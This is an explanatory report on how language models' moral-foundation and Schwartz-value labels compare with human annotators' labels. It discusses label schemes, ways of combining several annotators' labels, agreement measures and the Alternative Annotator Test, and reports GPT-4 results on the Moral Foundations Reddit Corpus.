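# How closely language models agree with people when labelling moral content and values

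## What is being labelled, and by whom

Annotation means attaching labels or ratings to texts according to written instructions. To study moral language, social scientists collect tweets, news articles or forum comments, and annotators mark which moral concerns or values each text expresses. Other researchers ask annotators how right or wrong an act is. Until recently people did all of this work, which is slow because the labels require judgment and often training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce the same kinds of labels from a few lines of instructions. Whether researchers can use these labels in place of people's depends on how closely the two agree, and what agreement means depends on what the annotators had to decide.

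Annotators can be asked different moral questions about the same post. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a post from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The poster is planning a long Catholic wedding and has invited some atheist friends to the party but not the ceremony, to spare them boredom. One of the friends takes offence. An annotator asked which moral foundations the post expresses could answer care, because the poster wants to be considerate, and perhaps sanctity, because the quarrel is about a religious rite. Asked which Schwartz values it expresses, the same annotator might say benevolence and tradition. An annotator might also be asked whether the poster acted acceptably. Forum users disagreed about that, judging the poster to be in the wrong in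 471 comments but not in 397 others.

Foundations and values describe the text. Someone who thinks the poster behaved badly can still report that the post voices care, and someone with no religion can recognise an appeal to the sacred. A model that agrees with people on these labels has read the text roughly as they did. Acceptability is itself a moral judgment, so a model that agrees with people there has reached their verdict, which is a different achievement. The two kinds of label are related all the same. In the wedding thread, the odds of an appeal to care were about 1.6 times as high among comments that cleared the poster as among those that condemned them, while the odds of an appeal to fairness were 2.5 times as high among the condemning comments. (The foundation labels in that comparison came from a trained classifier, not from people.)

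### The two label schemes

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed moral foundations theory, which sorts moral intuitions into five kinds, each with a virtue side and a vice side. The definitions below follow the coding guide in Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues (2020), *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, and the examples paraphrase posts in Skorski and Landowska (2025), *Beyond Human Judgment*.

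| Foundation | Virtue side | Vice side | A text that expresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Care: kindness, protection | Harm: cruelty, suffering | Grief over children separated from their families at a border |
| Fairness | Fairness: justice, equality, honesty | Cheating: exploitation, injustice | A claim that everyone deserves healthcare whatever their income |
| Loyalty | Loyalty: solidarity with one's own group | Betrayal: abandoning that group | A call to stand with the troops |
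| Authority | Authority: duty, law, respect for tradition | Subversion: rebellion, disorder | A call to respect elders and follow traditional values |
| Purity (also called sanctity) | Purity: reverence for the body and for sacred things | Degradation: contamination, disgust | A claim that marriage is sacred and needs protecting |

The six-foundation version divides fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality is the concern that all people and groups should fare equally, as in the healthcare example. Proportionality is the concern that people should get what they have earned, as in a complaint that an idle colleague received the same bonus as a hard-working one. Some researchers have annotators mark virtue and vice separately, because a text that condemns cruelty doesn't necessarily praise kindness. This turns five foundations into ten labels. Other researchers merge virtue and vice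 again before scoring.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that guide a person's life across situations and that matter more to some people than to others. His original scheme has ten values. The short definitions here follow *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), and the four higher groups follow *SOLAR* (2025).

| Higher group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (excitement, novelty) |
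| Self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure); achievement (personal success); power (status, control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of acts that harm others or break norms); tradition (respect for cultural and religious customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to one); universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature) |

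Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbours such as conformity and tradition have compatible motives, while values on opposite sides conflict, as openness to change does with conservation and self-enhancement does with self-transcendence. The circle describes motives and does not rule out any combination of labels on a text. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) points out that people often weigh opposing values against each other when they argue, so both can appear in a single argument.

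The refined version of the scheme has 19 values. Several, such as "Self-direction: thought" and "Universalism: concern", are subdivisions of the original ten (*Human Values in a Single Sentence*, 2026). Finer labels leave more room for disagreement. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a social media post pointing out that not every disability is visible. All their annotators found that it strongly expressed universal concern and did not express tradition. They disagreed a good deal about humility, which is not a separate value among the original ten. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at a stranger, while others saw little humility in it.

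Schwartz's scheme also includes values that are not moral concerns, such as hedonism and achievement, so a post about a good holiday or a promotion may well get a Schwartz label but no moral foundation label.

### The annotators

Undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California labelled the Twitter corpus. They learned the labelling scheme in repeated training sessions, and early on they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed labels. Hoover and colleagues deliberately did not train the coders to reach consensus, because they considered the labels ultimately subjective and thought that training coders never to disagree would only hide that some texts have no settled reading.

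Their coding guide gives the example of someone who writes that everything going on with abortion these days is reprehensible. The statement is plainly moral, but the foundation it expresses depends on the writer. Fairness is the natural label if the writer is a secular liberal worried about women's rights, and purity if the writer is a conservative Christian. Coders usually know nothing about the writer. Under the guide, they rely mainly on what the text states and guess at intentions only where the guess is easy to defend. Reading too literally also leads to mistakes, since a person who wants to "murder" a dog for being too cute is not threatening harm.

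Coders also keep their own outlook after training. Of the 13 annotators whom Hoover and colleagues describe, ten placed themselves on the liberal side, one in the middle and two on the conservative side. A model that matches their labels is therefore matching the judgement of mostly liberal students at one American university.

Crowdworkers are people recruited online who get little training. They are cheaper, and researchers can hire hundreds of them, so the labels reflect a wider range of outlooks. A theoretical argument for using them is that, if moral reactions are quick intuitions, untrained readers may capture them better than students who have learned a codebook. Experts in moral psychology mostly have smaller roles. They write the instructions and word lists, and sometimes referee disagreements between a model and the annotators.

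### From several labels to one

Annotators differ, so before scoring a model, researchers usually combine several people's labels into one reference label, which is treated as correct. The two common ways of combining labels can give opposite results for the same text.

One tweet in the Twitter corpus, tagged #alllivesmatter, warns that somebody is engineering and financing a race war in America. Three coders labelled it, and Nguyen and colleagues report each coder's choice.

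| | Labels chosen | After merging virtue and vice |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | Harm | Care |
| Coder 2 | Care, fairness | Care, fairness |
| Coder 3 | Harm | Care |
| Majority rule | | Care |
| Any-annotator rule | | Care, fairness |

Under the majority rule, a category counts if most annotators marked it. Only one annotator in three marked fairness, so the tweet does not count as expressing fairness. Under the any-annotator rule, one mark is enough, so it does. A model that answers "care and fairness" is therefore right under the any-annotator rule but gives a false positive under the majority rule. A model that answers "care" alone is right under the majority rule but misses fairness under the any-annotator rule.

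Over a whole corpus, the majority and any-annotator rules give very different results. Hoover and colleagues' majority counts add up to 3,067 labels of purity or degradation, so at most 9% of the tweets carry either one. Nguyen and colleagues merged purity and degradation into a single label and applied the any-annotator rule to nearly the same tweets. They found the merged label in 22.3% of them.

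They defend the looser rule on the grounds that annotators working from intuition are more likely to overlook a foundation than to imagine one. They also accepted noisier labels to get as much training material as possible for their classifier. But the rule lets one careless annotator create a label alone. Skorski and Landowska object to strict majority voting because they think it keeps only the less ambiguous cases and drops the subtle ones. They use neither rule and instead estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of disagreement.

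The definition of a "majority" label needs checking in each study. Hoover and colleagues counted a label if at least half the annotators gave it, so two out of four was enough. Most of their tweets about the 2016 US election had four annotators. Among the election tweets with an even number of annotators, 61% of the majority labels were given by exactly half of them.

### Three English corpora

Much of the English-language evidence on moral foundations comes from three collections of labelled text.

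| Corpus | Texts | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 33,686 tweets on seven topics | 23 trained annotators |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | About 16,000 to 18,000 comments, depending on the release | 6 trained coders |
| News corpus behind the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary | 54,867 segments of news text | 654 crowdworkers |

The figures for annotators, tweets and news segments come from Skorski and Landowska, and other researchers report different ones. Hoover and colleagues reported 35,108 tweets and 13 annotators for the Twitter corpus, while Nguyen and colleagues found 34,987 unique tweets in the released file. Nguyen and colleagues also report 27 trained annotators for the Reddit corpus instead of six, and 854 crowdworkers for the news corpus, of whom 557 remained after quality checks. Studies that name the same corpus may therefore have scored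 models on somewhat different texts and against different people's labels.

The Twitter corpus covers Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests of 2015, the 2016 election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo and a set of tweets collected for research on hate speech. At least three annotators read each tweet. Moral language is rare on Twitter, so Hoover and colleagues used a word-similarity score to pick out tweets likely to contain each virtue and vice, then added others. The corpus is therefore not a random sample of Twitter. Even so, by majority vote about 90% of the hate-speech tweets were nonmoral, against fewer than 20% of those about the hurricane.

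The Reddit comments come from 12 forums on American politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The coders used the six-foundation scheme plus a "thin morality" label for comments that are clearly moral but fit no particular foundation. The comments are on average about twice as long as the tweets, so annotators have more context and more to disagree about.

For the news corpus, each crowdworker received an article and one foundation, and highlighted every passage that expressed that foundation. Researchers later split the articles into sentences or segments and carried the highlights over. A worker looking for loyalty had no reason to mark harm, so a passage may lack a harm label only because nobody checked it for harm. A missing label is therefore weaker evidence that a foundation is absent than it is in the other two corpora, where coders considered every foundation for every text.

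### Why researchers turned to language models, and what parity means

Before language models, researchers usually labelled moral content with a dictionary, in which each word was tied to a moral foundation, and a program that counted those words in a text. The method is transparent and easy to run, but it makes crude mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 140-word post about a sister's drug addiction, which one dictionary tagged as expressing authority because it contains the word "refuses" once. The same dictionary linked "father" to authority and "mother" to care. Different dictionaries also share few words, and almost nine in ten words in the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary appear in neither of its two main predecessors.

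Classifiers trained on labelled examples did better, at least on texts like those they had learned from. They transferred less well to new material, since people express the same concern in different words when discussing a hurricane than when discussing a protest. Nguyen and colleagues trained their own classifier on all three corpora. It performed well on some outside collections and clearly less well on others, though they suspect that poor labels in those collections explain part of the drop. A large language model may avoid the problem because it needs no labelled examples from the new domain. Skorski and Landowska simply instructed the models to mark each of the five foundations true or false.

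This report uses parity as the standard for judging such labels. A model reaches parity when it agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other, on the same items and by the same measure. The items must be the same because a model scored only on clear-cut tweets has an easier task than coders who also had to label ambiguous ones. The reference label can also favour the coders who helped to build it. Under the any-annotator rule, a category counts if even one coder marked it, so a model can produce false positives but those coders cannot.

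Parity is also easy to reach when people are divided. In the wedding thread, two randomly chosen comments have the same verdict about 50% of the time. A model that judged the poster to be in the wrong would match 54% of the comments, so it would reach parity on that post while disagreeing with almost half of the commenters.

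## How agreement is measured

Suppose trained coders label 1,000 comments and mark 50 as expressing loyalty. A model reads the same comments and flags 100, including 35 of the coders' 50. Each comment then falls into one of four groups: marked by both, by the coders only, by the model only, or by neither.

| | Coders: loyalty | Coders: no loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model: loyalty | 35 | 65 |
| Model: no loyalty | 15 | 885 |

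The common measures for yes/no labels all start from these four counts. Depending on the measure, the model scores anything from 0.35 to 0.92.

### A single yes/no label

Raw agreement is the share of comments that the model and the coders label the same way, which here is (35 + 885) / 1,000 = 0.92. Nearly all of it comes from the 885 comments in which neither found loyalty. A model that never flagged loyalty would score higher, at 0.95.

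Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In this formula, pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the coders and the model each marked loyalty at their own rate but chose the comments at random. The coders mark 5% of the comments and the model marks 10%. By chance, both would mark 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of the comments and both would pass over 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of them, so pₑ is 0.86. Raw agreement is 0.06 higher than pₑ, out of a possible 0.14, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43.

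PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, uses the same formula but fixes pₑ at one half for any yes/no label, however rare. The formula then simplifies to 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.84 in this case. PABAK is a linear rescaling of raw agreement, so it has the same weakness.

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct (35 of 100, or 0.35), and recall is the share of the loyalty comments that it found (35 of 50, or 0.70). F1 combines them:

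F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and here it is 0.47. The 885 easy comments, which the model left unflagged, do not affect it. Balanced accuracy uses them only as a share of the 950 other comments, which is 0.93. The average of that share and the recall of 0.70 is 0.82.

A researcher could truthfully report 92% agreement for this model, or an F1 below one half. Which number matters depends on how the labels will be used. Someone collecting examples of loyalty would have to discard almost two thirds of what the model flagged. Someone estimating how common loyalty is would get 10% when the coders' figure is 5%. Balanced accuracy barely reflects either problem, because the 65 false flags are a small share of the 950 comments without loyalty. Because loyalty is so rare, missing one loyalty comment lowers balanced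 accuracy as much as 19 false flags do.

The next table adds two cases. The first is the model that never flags loyalty. The second is a model that, like the original, finds 70% of the loyalty comments and wrongly flags 7% of the rest, but is applied to a collection where half the comments express loyalty.

| Measure | Original model, loyalty in 5% | Never flags, loyalty in 5% | Same skill, loyalty in 50% |
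|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | 0 | 0.63 |

The best argument against kappa is in the last column, where the model's kappa drops from 0.63 to 0.43 when loyalty is rare, even though the model is no worse at recognising it. People who prefer PABAK want to avoid this drop, but PABAK rises when the label is rare, and it gives the useless model the higher score. For a rare yes/no label, kappa or F1 is the safer main figure, with precision and recall reported next to it to show which kind of mistake the model makes.

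### Several annotators and several labels

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa can compare more. Every text must have the same number of labels, but the annotators can differ from one text to the next. In Fleiss' kappa, pₒ is the share of annotator pairs who agree on a text, averaged over all texts. pₑ is found by squaring each category's share of all the labels and adding up the squares.

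Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two labels on the same text, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. The researcher decides how much each mismatch counts. For categories, every mismatch usually counts as one. For ratings, researchers often use the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha because it works with many annotators, missing labels, and both categories and ordered ratings. In the loyalty example, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are both 0.42, almost the same as Cohen's kappa.

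When a text can carry several labels, as with moral foundations, researchers usually treat each category as a separate yes/no question and then combine the results as macro or micro F1. Suppose the model from the example also labels care, which 300 of the 1,000 comments express, and that it flags 300 comments and gets 240 right. Its F1 for care is 0.80. Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for care and loyalty, 0.63. Micro F1 adds up the hits and errors for both categories before applying the formula, which gives 0.73 because care is more common and so counts for more. Macro F1 suits studies in which the rare foundations matter as much as the common ones.

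"Macro F1" has a second meaning for a single yes/no question, where it is the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". The loyalty model scores 0.47 on "yes" and 0.96 on "no", so its macro F1 in this sense is 0.71. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) reports macro F1 for models judging whether a German passage uses a moral value to back a demand. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 for the two people who first sorted those texts. Macro F1 and kappa measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether the models did as well as the people.

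### Ratings

Asked how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 to 5, a model can put the acts in the right order, or it can land close to people's numbers. Rank correlation measures the order. Spearman's version ranks the acts once by people's ratings and once by the model's, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each act, and computes, for n acts without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of acts that the model and people order the same way, minus the share they order differently. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. It can also be used within a single text, for instance to compare how a person and a model rank 19 Schwartz values by how strongly a post expresses them.

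Mean absolute error is the average gap between the model's ratings and people's, regardless of direction. If people rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4, a model that answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect rank correlation and a mean absolute error of 1. A model that answers 3 every time has the same error, although its ratings don't distinguish between the acts. A study of ratings therefore needs both measures.

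Lopsided ratings cause the same problem as rare labels. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives an example in which experts rated the factual consistency of news summaries. Their majority rating was 5, the top score, in 89% of cases, so an annotator who always answered 5 would match the majority 89% of the time. But the correlation can be near zero for an annotator who gives almost everything a 5, even if most of those 5s match other people's ratings.

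### Agreement among people on the three corpora

Skorski and Landowska report PABAK for the human annotators of the three English corpora.

| | Reddit | Twitter | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctity | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Care | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Any moral content | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Adding one to each of these figures and halving the sum converts it back to raw agreement. Raw agreement on sanctity is about 92% on Reddit, 79% on Twitter and 72% in the news corpus. Raw agreement on whether a Reddit comment had any moral content is 69%.

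In this table, the Reddit coders' agreement is higher on sanctity than on whether a comment was moral, but differences in how often they used each label could produce much the same pattern, even if sanctity was no easier to recognise. If two coders ignore the text and each mark a share q of the comments at random, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which gives a PABAK of (1 − 2q)². This is zero if they mark half the comments and 0.83 if they mark 4.5%, the same as the figure for sanctity on Reddit.

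The real coders were surely not guessing, but PABAK alone cannot show how much better than chance they did. The table doesn't include how often coders used each label, so kappa can only be calculated by assuming a rate. If each Reddit coder marked sanctity in 10% of comments, a PABAK of 0.83 would correspond to a kappa of 0.53; at 6%, kappa would be only 0.25. Moral content of any kind is more common, because a comment needs to express only one foundation to count. If coders found it in 40% to 60% of comments, its kappa would be between 0.35 and 0.38, close to its PABAK. Coders might therefore agree less about sanctity than about moral content after correcting for chance. That is plausible because Skorski and Landowska estimate that the average Reddit coder missed sanctity in 55% of the comments that expressed it.

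Comparisons between corpora need the same care. The tweets were selected because they were likely to be moral, so labels are more common in the Twitter corpus, which can lower PABAK even if the coders are no worse. The news figures may be low because the crowdworkers had limited training, or because they had the different task of checking one foundation at a time. The perfect 1.00 for moral content in the news corpus is an artefact, because that category has only positive labels and annotators could not disagree. Skorski and Landowska call the category unreliable in that corpus.

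They give no reason for choosing PABAK. They score the models with balanced accuracy, precision, recall and the two error rates, which they describe only as standard. Becker and colleagues briefly explain that they use PABAK because it adjusts kappa for prevalence and bias, where bias means that some annotators use a label more readily than others. They also computed Fleiss' kappa on the same 150 texts, and it was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower on average. One likely reason is that they had chosen a balanced set, with 73 texts that moralised and 77 that did not. Because they published both figures, readers can check whether the rarity of a label has inflated the result, which they cannot do from the table for the three English corpora.

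### The human baseline

A model's score means little, even on a well-chosen measure, unless people have been scored the same way. Calderon and colleagues ask whether an F1 of 0.6 is high enough for a model to replace annotators, and point out that there is no accepted threshold. Omar and colleagues add that individual annotators also disagree with the majority label, so a person would fall short of a perfect score too, by an amount that varies by task.

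The most common mistake is to compare a model's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between two people. A majority label is more reliable than the individual labels behind it because individual mistakes partly cancel out, so anyone is likely to agree with it more often than with another person. Suppose three coders and a model each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The model will agree with the coders' majority label about 74% of the time, while any two coders will agree with each other 68% of the time, even though the model is no more accurate than they are.

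| Comparison | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| One coder with another | 0.68 |
| The model with the majority of the three coders | 0.74 |
| One coder with the majority, own vote included | 0.84 |
| One coder with each of the other two, averaged | 0.68 |
| The model with each of the same two, averaged | 0.68 |

Only the last two rows show that the model and the coders are equally good. The model looks six points better than the coders if the first two rows are compared. Comparing the second and third rows makes it look ten points worse, because each coder helped decide which labels counted as correct.

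Those two rows use the leave-one-out method. The researcher sets one coder aside, scores both that coder and the model against the remaining coders, and repeats this for each coder. Texts in moral corpora often have just three coders, so leaving one out leaves two, and if they disagree there is no majority to match. Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier leave-one-out ranking of moral annotators as statistically weak, which is one reason they estimate the true labels instead.

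In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared agreement between models and people with agreement among people, without using a reference label. They labelled political texts themselves, using the same written codebook they gave the models. They did not discuss hard cases with each other, because any shared understanding missing from the codebook would have given the people an advantage. In their view, a mismatch between a model's label and a human reference label does not show whether the model is wrong, the reference label is wrong, or the text supports both readings.

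Some studies ask people to approve the model's labels, without a baseline for comparison. For *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), 12 graduate students checked whether a model's value labels on 120 moral dilemmas were appropriate, with three students answering yes or no for each dilemma. They approved 80.3% of the labels based on moral foundations and 83.5% of those based on Schwartz values. Approval is an easier test than agreement because a person who would have chosen fairness may still accept care as a reasonable answer, and seeing the model's label first may make it look more natural. It is also hard to say whether 80% is high without the approval rate for labels written by people.

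### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues turned the leave-one-out comparison into a five-step test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three annotators. In most of their experiments, it also needed 50 to 100 texts that the model and every annotator had labelled.

1. Set one annotator aside. On each text, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the annotator who was set aside. For ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.
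2. Count the share of texts on which the model did at least as well as that annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract a tolerance, ε, from the annotator's share. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
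5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the proportion of annotators whom the model beat in this sense. The model passes if the rate is at least one half.

The tolerance exists because a model's labels cost far less than a person's, so a researcher may reasonably accept slightly worse ones. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Because ties cancel out in the subtraction, a tolerance of 0.15 means the model may lose to a trained annotator on up to 15 more texts in every hundred than it wins. A model can therefore pass while agreeing with people somewhat less than they agree with each other.

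The #alllivesmatter tweet from the Twitter corpus shows how the scoring works. Coder 2 marked fairness and the other two did not. A model that also leaves fairness out wins against coder 2, because it matches both of the other coders and coder 2 matches neither. It ties with coder 1, because each matches one of the other two coders. A model that marked fairness would tie with all three. With three coders and a yes/no label, a model can lose on a text only if its label differs from all three coders' labels.

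That makes the test very easy to pass when labels are rare. Suppose all three coders mark loyalty in the same 5% of comments. A model that never marks it does worse than each coder on those comments and equally well on the rest, so it trails each coder by 0.05 and passes, given enough texts, even with the strictest recommended tolerance. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose a correction that weights each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is. Texts with loyalty and texts without it then have equal total weight, much as in balanced accuracy. Anyone who applies the test to moral foundations one at a time will need this correction.

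None of the ten datasets in the original study uses moral foundations or Schwartz values. The closest is a set of climate change articles. Four trained annotators answered 22 yes/no questions about how each article framed its story, including some on moral framing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, beat all four annotators at a tolerance of 0.15, as did three other commercial models. Calderon and colleagues give one result for all 22 questions together, so the models may have done better or worse on the moral ones. The dataset also provides an example of the mismatched comparison. GPT-4o agreed with the majority label 80% of the time and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time, but these similar figures measure different things.

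The test also requires each annotator to have labelled at least 30 texts for the t-test to be reliable. Annotators in crowdsourced collections have often labelled fewer, and sometimes nobody recorded who gave which label. Omar and colleagues, who include the original test's three authors, designed a successor for such data. It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, by at most a tenth, and it must stay within that limit reliably when the texts and labels are repeatedly redrawn.

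They applied it to one moral dataset, Scruples, in which people judge real-life anecdotes like those on r/AmItheAsshole. This tests verdicts rather than which values a text expresses. Among people alone, alpha was 0.38, and a model could lower it to about 0.32 and stay within the limit. When models reasoned step by step before answering, replacing one person in three with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45. Alpha was 0.39 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.35 with its GPT-5.6 Luna. Six small models with downloadable weights lowered it to between 0.08 and 0.27.

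A model can raise its agreement by giving the answer that most people give, so an alpha of 0.45 does not mean that Gemini judges better than people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, a model that always gives the majority answer earns the best possible score in their test, even though it never gives a minority answer. Omar and colleagues therefore suggest running the test separately within groups of annotators. When they tried this on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with labels from everyone, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Each group needs at least three annotators per text, so the test could not be run for conservatives on the Twitter corpus, which has only two conservative coders.

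## GPT models against trained coders on Reddit comments

Several groups of researchers have tested language models on the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, so different models and methods can be compared on largely the same comments. To produce the human labels, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept the five who agreed best with the others and were most committed to the project. These five labelled the rest of the corpus, and at least three of them read each comment. Choosing coders partly for their agreement makes the human baseline a little harder to match.

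Trager and colleagues picked half of the comments because their wording was close to a list of moral terms, but labels are still rare. They counted a label if at least half of a comment's coders gave it. By that rule, 2,032 comments express care, 598 express loyalty and only 323 (about 2% of the corpus) express purity. Most of the kappas they published are low while the PABAK values are medium to high, as one would expect with labels this rare.

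### GPT-4 in early 2024

Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on all 16,123 comments in January 2024 and its successor GPT-4 Turbo a month later. In each prompt, they named one foundation, defined it briefly and asked the model to answer 1 if the comment expressed it and 0 if not. They gave the models no labelled examples.

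Accuracy was between 0.899 and 0.980 for each foundation, mostly because the labels are so rare. The F1 scores were much lower.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Any moral content | 0.653 | 0.677 |
| Care | 0.534 | 0.497 |
| Purity | 0.192 | 0.144 |
| Proportionality | 0.174 | 0.130 |

Rathje and colleagues put equality, loyalty and authority in an appendix. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, give the average F1 from these runs as 0.34 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. If those averages cover the six foundations, the three in the appendix must have averaged about 0.38 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for GPT-4 Turbo. The newer model was therefore somewhat worse at telling foundations apart, but slightly better at spotting moral content in general.

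Rathje and colleagues suggest that GPT has trouble with complex or hard-to-define concepts. They may be right, but they did not score individual coders the same way, and a coder measured against the majority might also do badly on purity. They also left out some comments on sensitive topics because the cloud service they used to run the models blocked them. Comments about violence or sex seem especially likely to express care or purity.

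### Asking first whether a comment is moral

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models meet moral values*, compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with four open-weight models: Llama 3 70B, Mixtral, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. They merged equality and proportionality into fairness and tested two designs. In the one-prompt design, they asked the model whether a comment was moral and, if so, which foundations it expressed. In the two-prompt design, they first asked only whether the comment was moral and, if the model answered yes, then asked for a yes or no on each foundation.

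Splitting the task, so that GPT-4 first judged whether a comment was moral and then assigned foundations, raised its overall F1 from 0.50 to 0.55. With a single prompt, GPT-4 labelled far too many comments moral. It caught 99% of the comments the coders considered moral, but the coders agreed with only 57% of the comments it flagged. (The published table swaps these two figures, which contradicts both the reported accuracy and Bulla and colleagues' description.) With the split task, GPT-4 rejected more of the nonmoral comments before assigning foundations. Its precision on the foundations rose from 0.39 to 0.48, while recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.70.

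Bulla and colleagues think GPT-4 may have handled the longer prompt less well and treated the list of foundations as a constraint on its answer, but they did not test this explanation. When the task was split, Mistral 7B improved from 0.24 to 0.43, but GPT-3.5 fell from 0.50 to 0.48 and Mixtral from 0.43 to 0.41.

The next table gives GPT-4's F1 with whichever design worked better overall for that foundation. This was the two-prompt design for everything except loyalty.

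| | Everyday life | US politics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fairness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Loyalty | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Purity | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| All five, weighted by frequency | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Bulla and colleagues attribute the lower score on political comments to weaker agreement among the coders, which makes the reference labels less reliable. But most of the difference is in the care label, and GPT-4 did slightly better on fairness and authority in political comments than in everyday ones.

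These scores are well above those of Rathje and colleagues, who also used GPT-4, partly because the comments were easier to label. Bulla and colleagues left out the comments on French politics because the coders agreed so little on them. They also dropped comments with only one coder, comments whose coders were unsure, and comments that one coder labelled nonmoral and another labelled with a moral foundation. This left 5,594 of the 17,886 comments (31%).

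In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) object that Bulla and colleagues biased the evaluation by removing ambiguous comments and by the way they handled disagreement between coders. The first complaint is sound, because removing ambiguous comments makes a model look better, and a researcher who wants a whole corpus labelled cannot leave out the hard two thirds. The majority rule also removes subtle cases by dropping minority labels, but its effect on the score is less obvious. It can make a model look worse, because a model that notices one of these cases gets a false positive.

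### Scoring coders and models alike

Bulla and colleagues scored individual coders as if they were models, which most studies of this corpus do not do. They applied the leave-one-out method to all six coders of the everyday comments, using only comments that at least three coders had labelled.

The next table compares the coders' average F1 with GPT-4's in the two-prompt design. The weighted average gives more weight to coders with more data, and the plain average counts every coder equally.

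| | Coders, weighted | GPT-4, weighted | Coders, plain | GPT-4, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| All five | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the trained coders on care, loyalty and purity, and about the same on fairness. On authority, which of them scored higher depends on how the scores are averaged. GPT-3.5 with one prompt had the highest fairness score, a weighted F1 of 0.58. The best downloadable model, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.57 across all five foundations, just below the coders' 0.59.

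By early 2025, a published study had found that GPT-4 matched the average trained coder at labelling moral foundations, at least on everyday comments that had survived the filtering. Bulla and colleagues write that comments on US politics gave comparable insights, but they don't report the figures. They say GPT-4 did this well because its answers resemble the coders' combined judgment more than a typical single coder's do.

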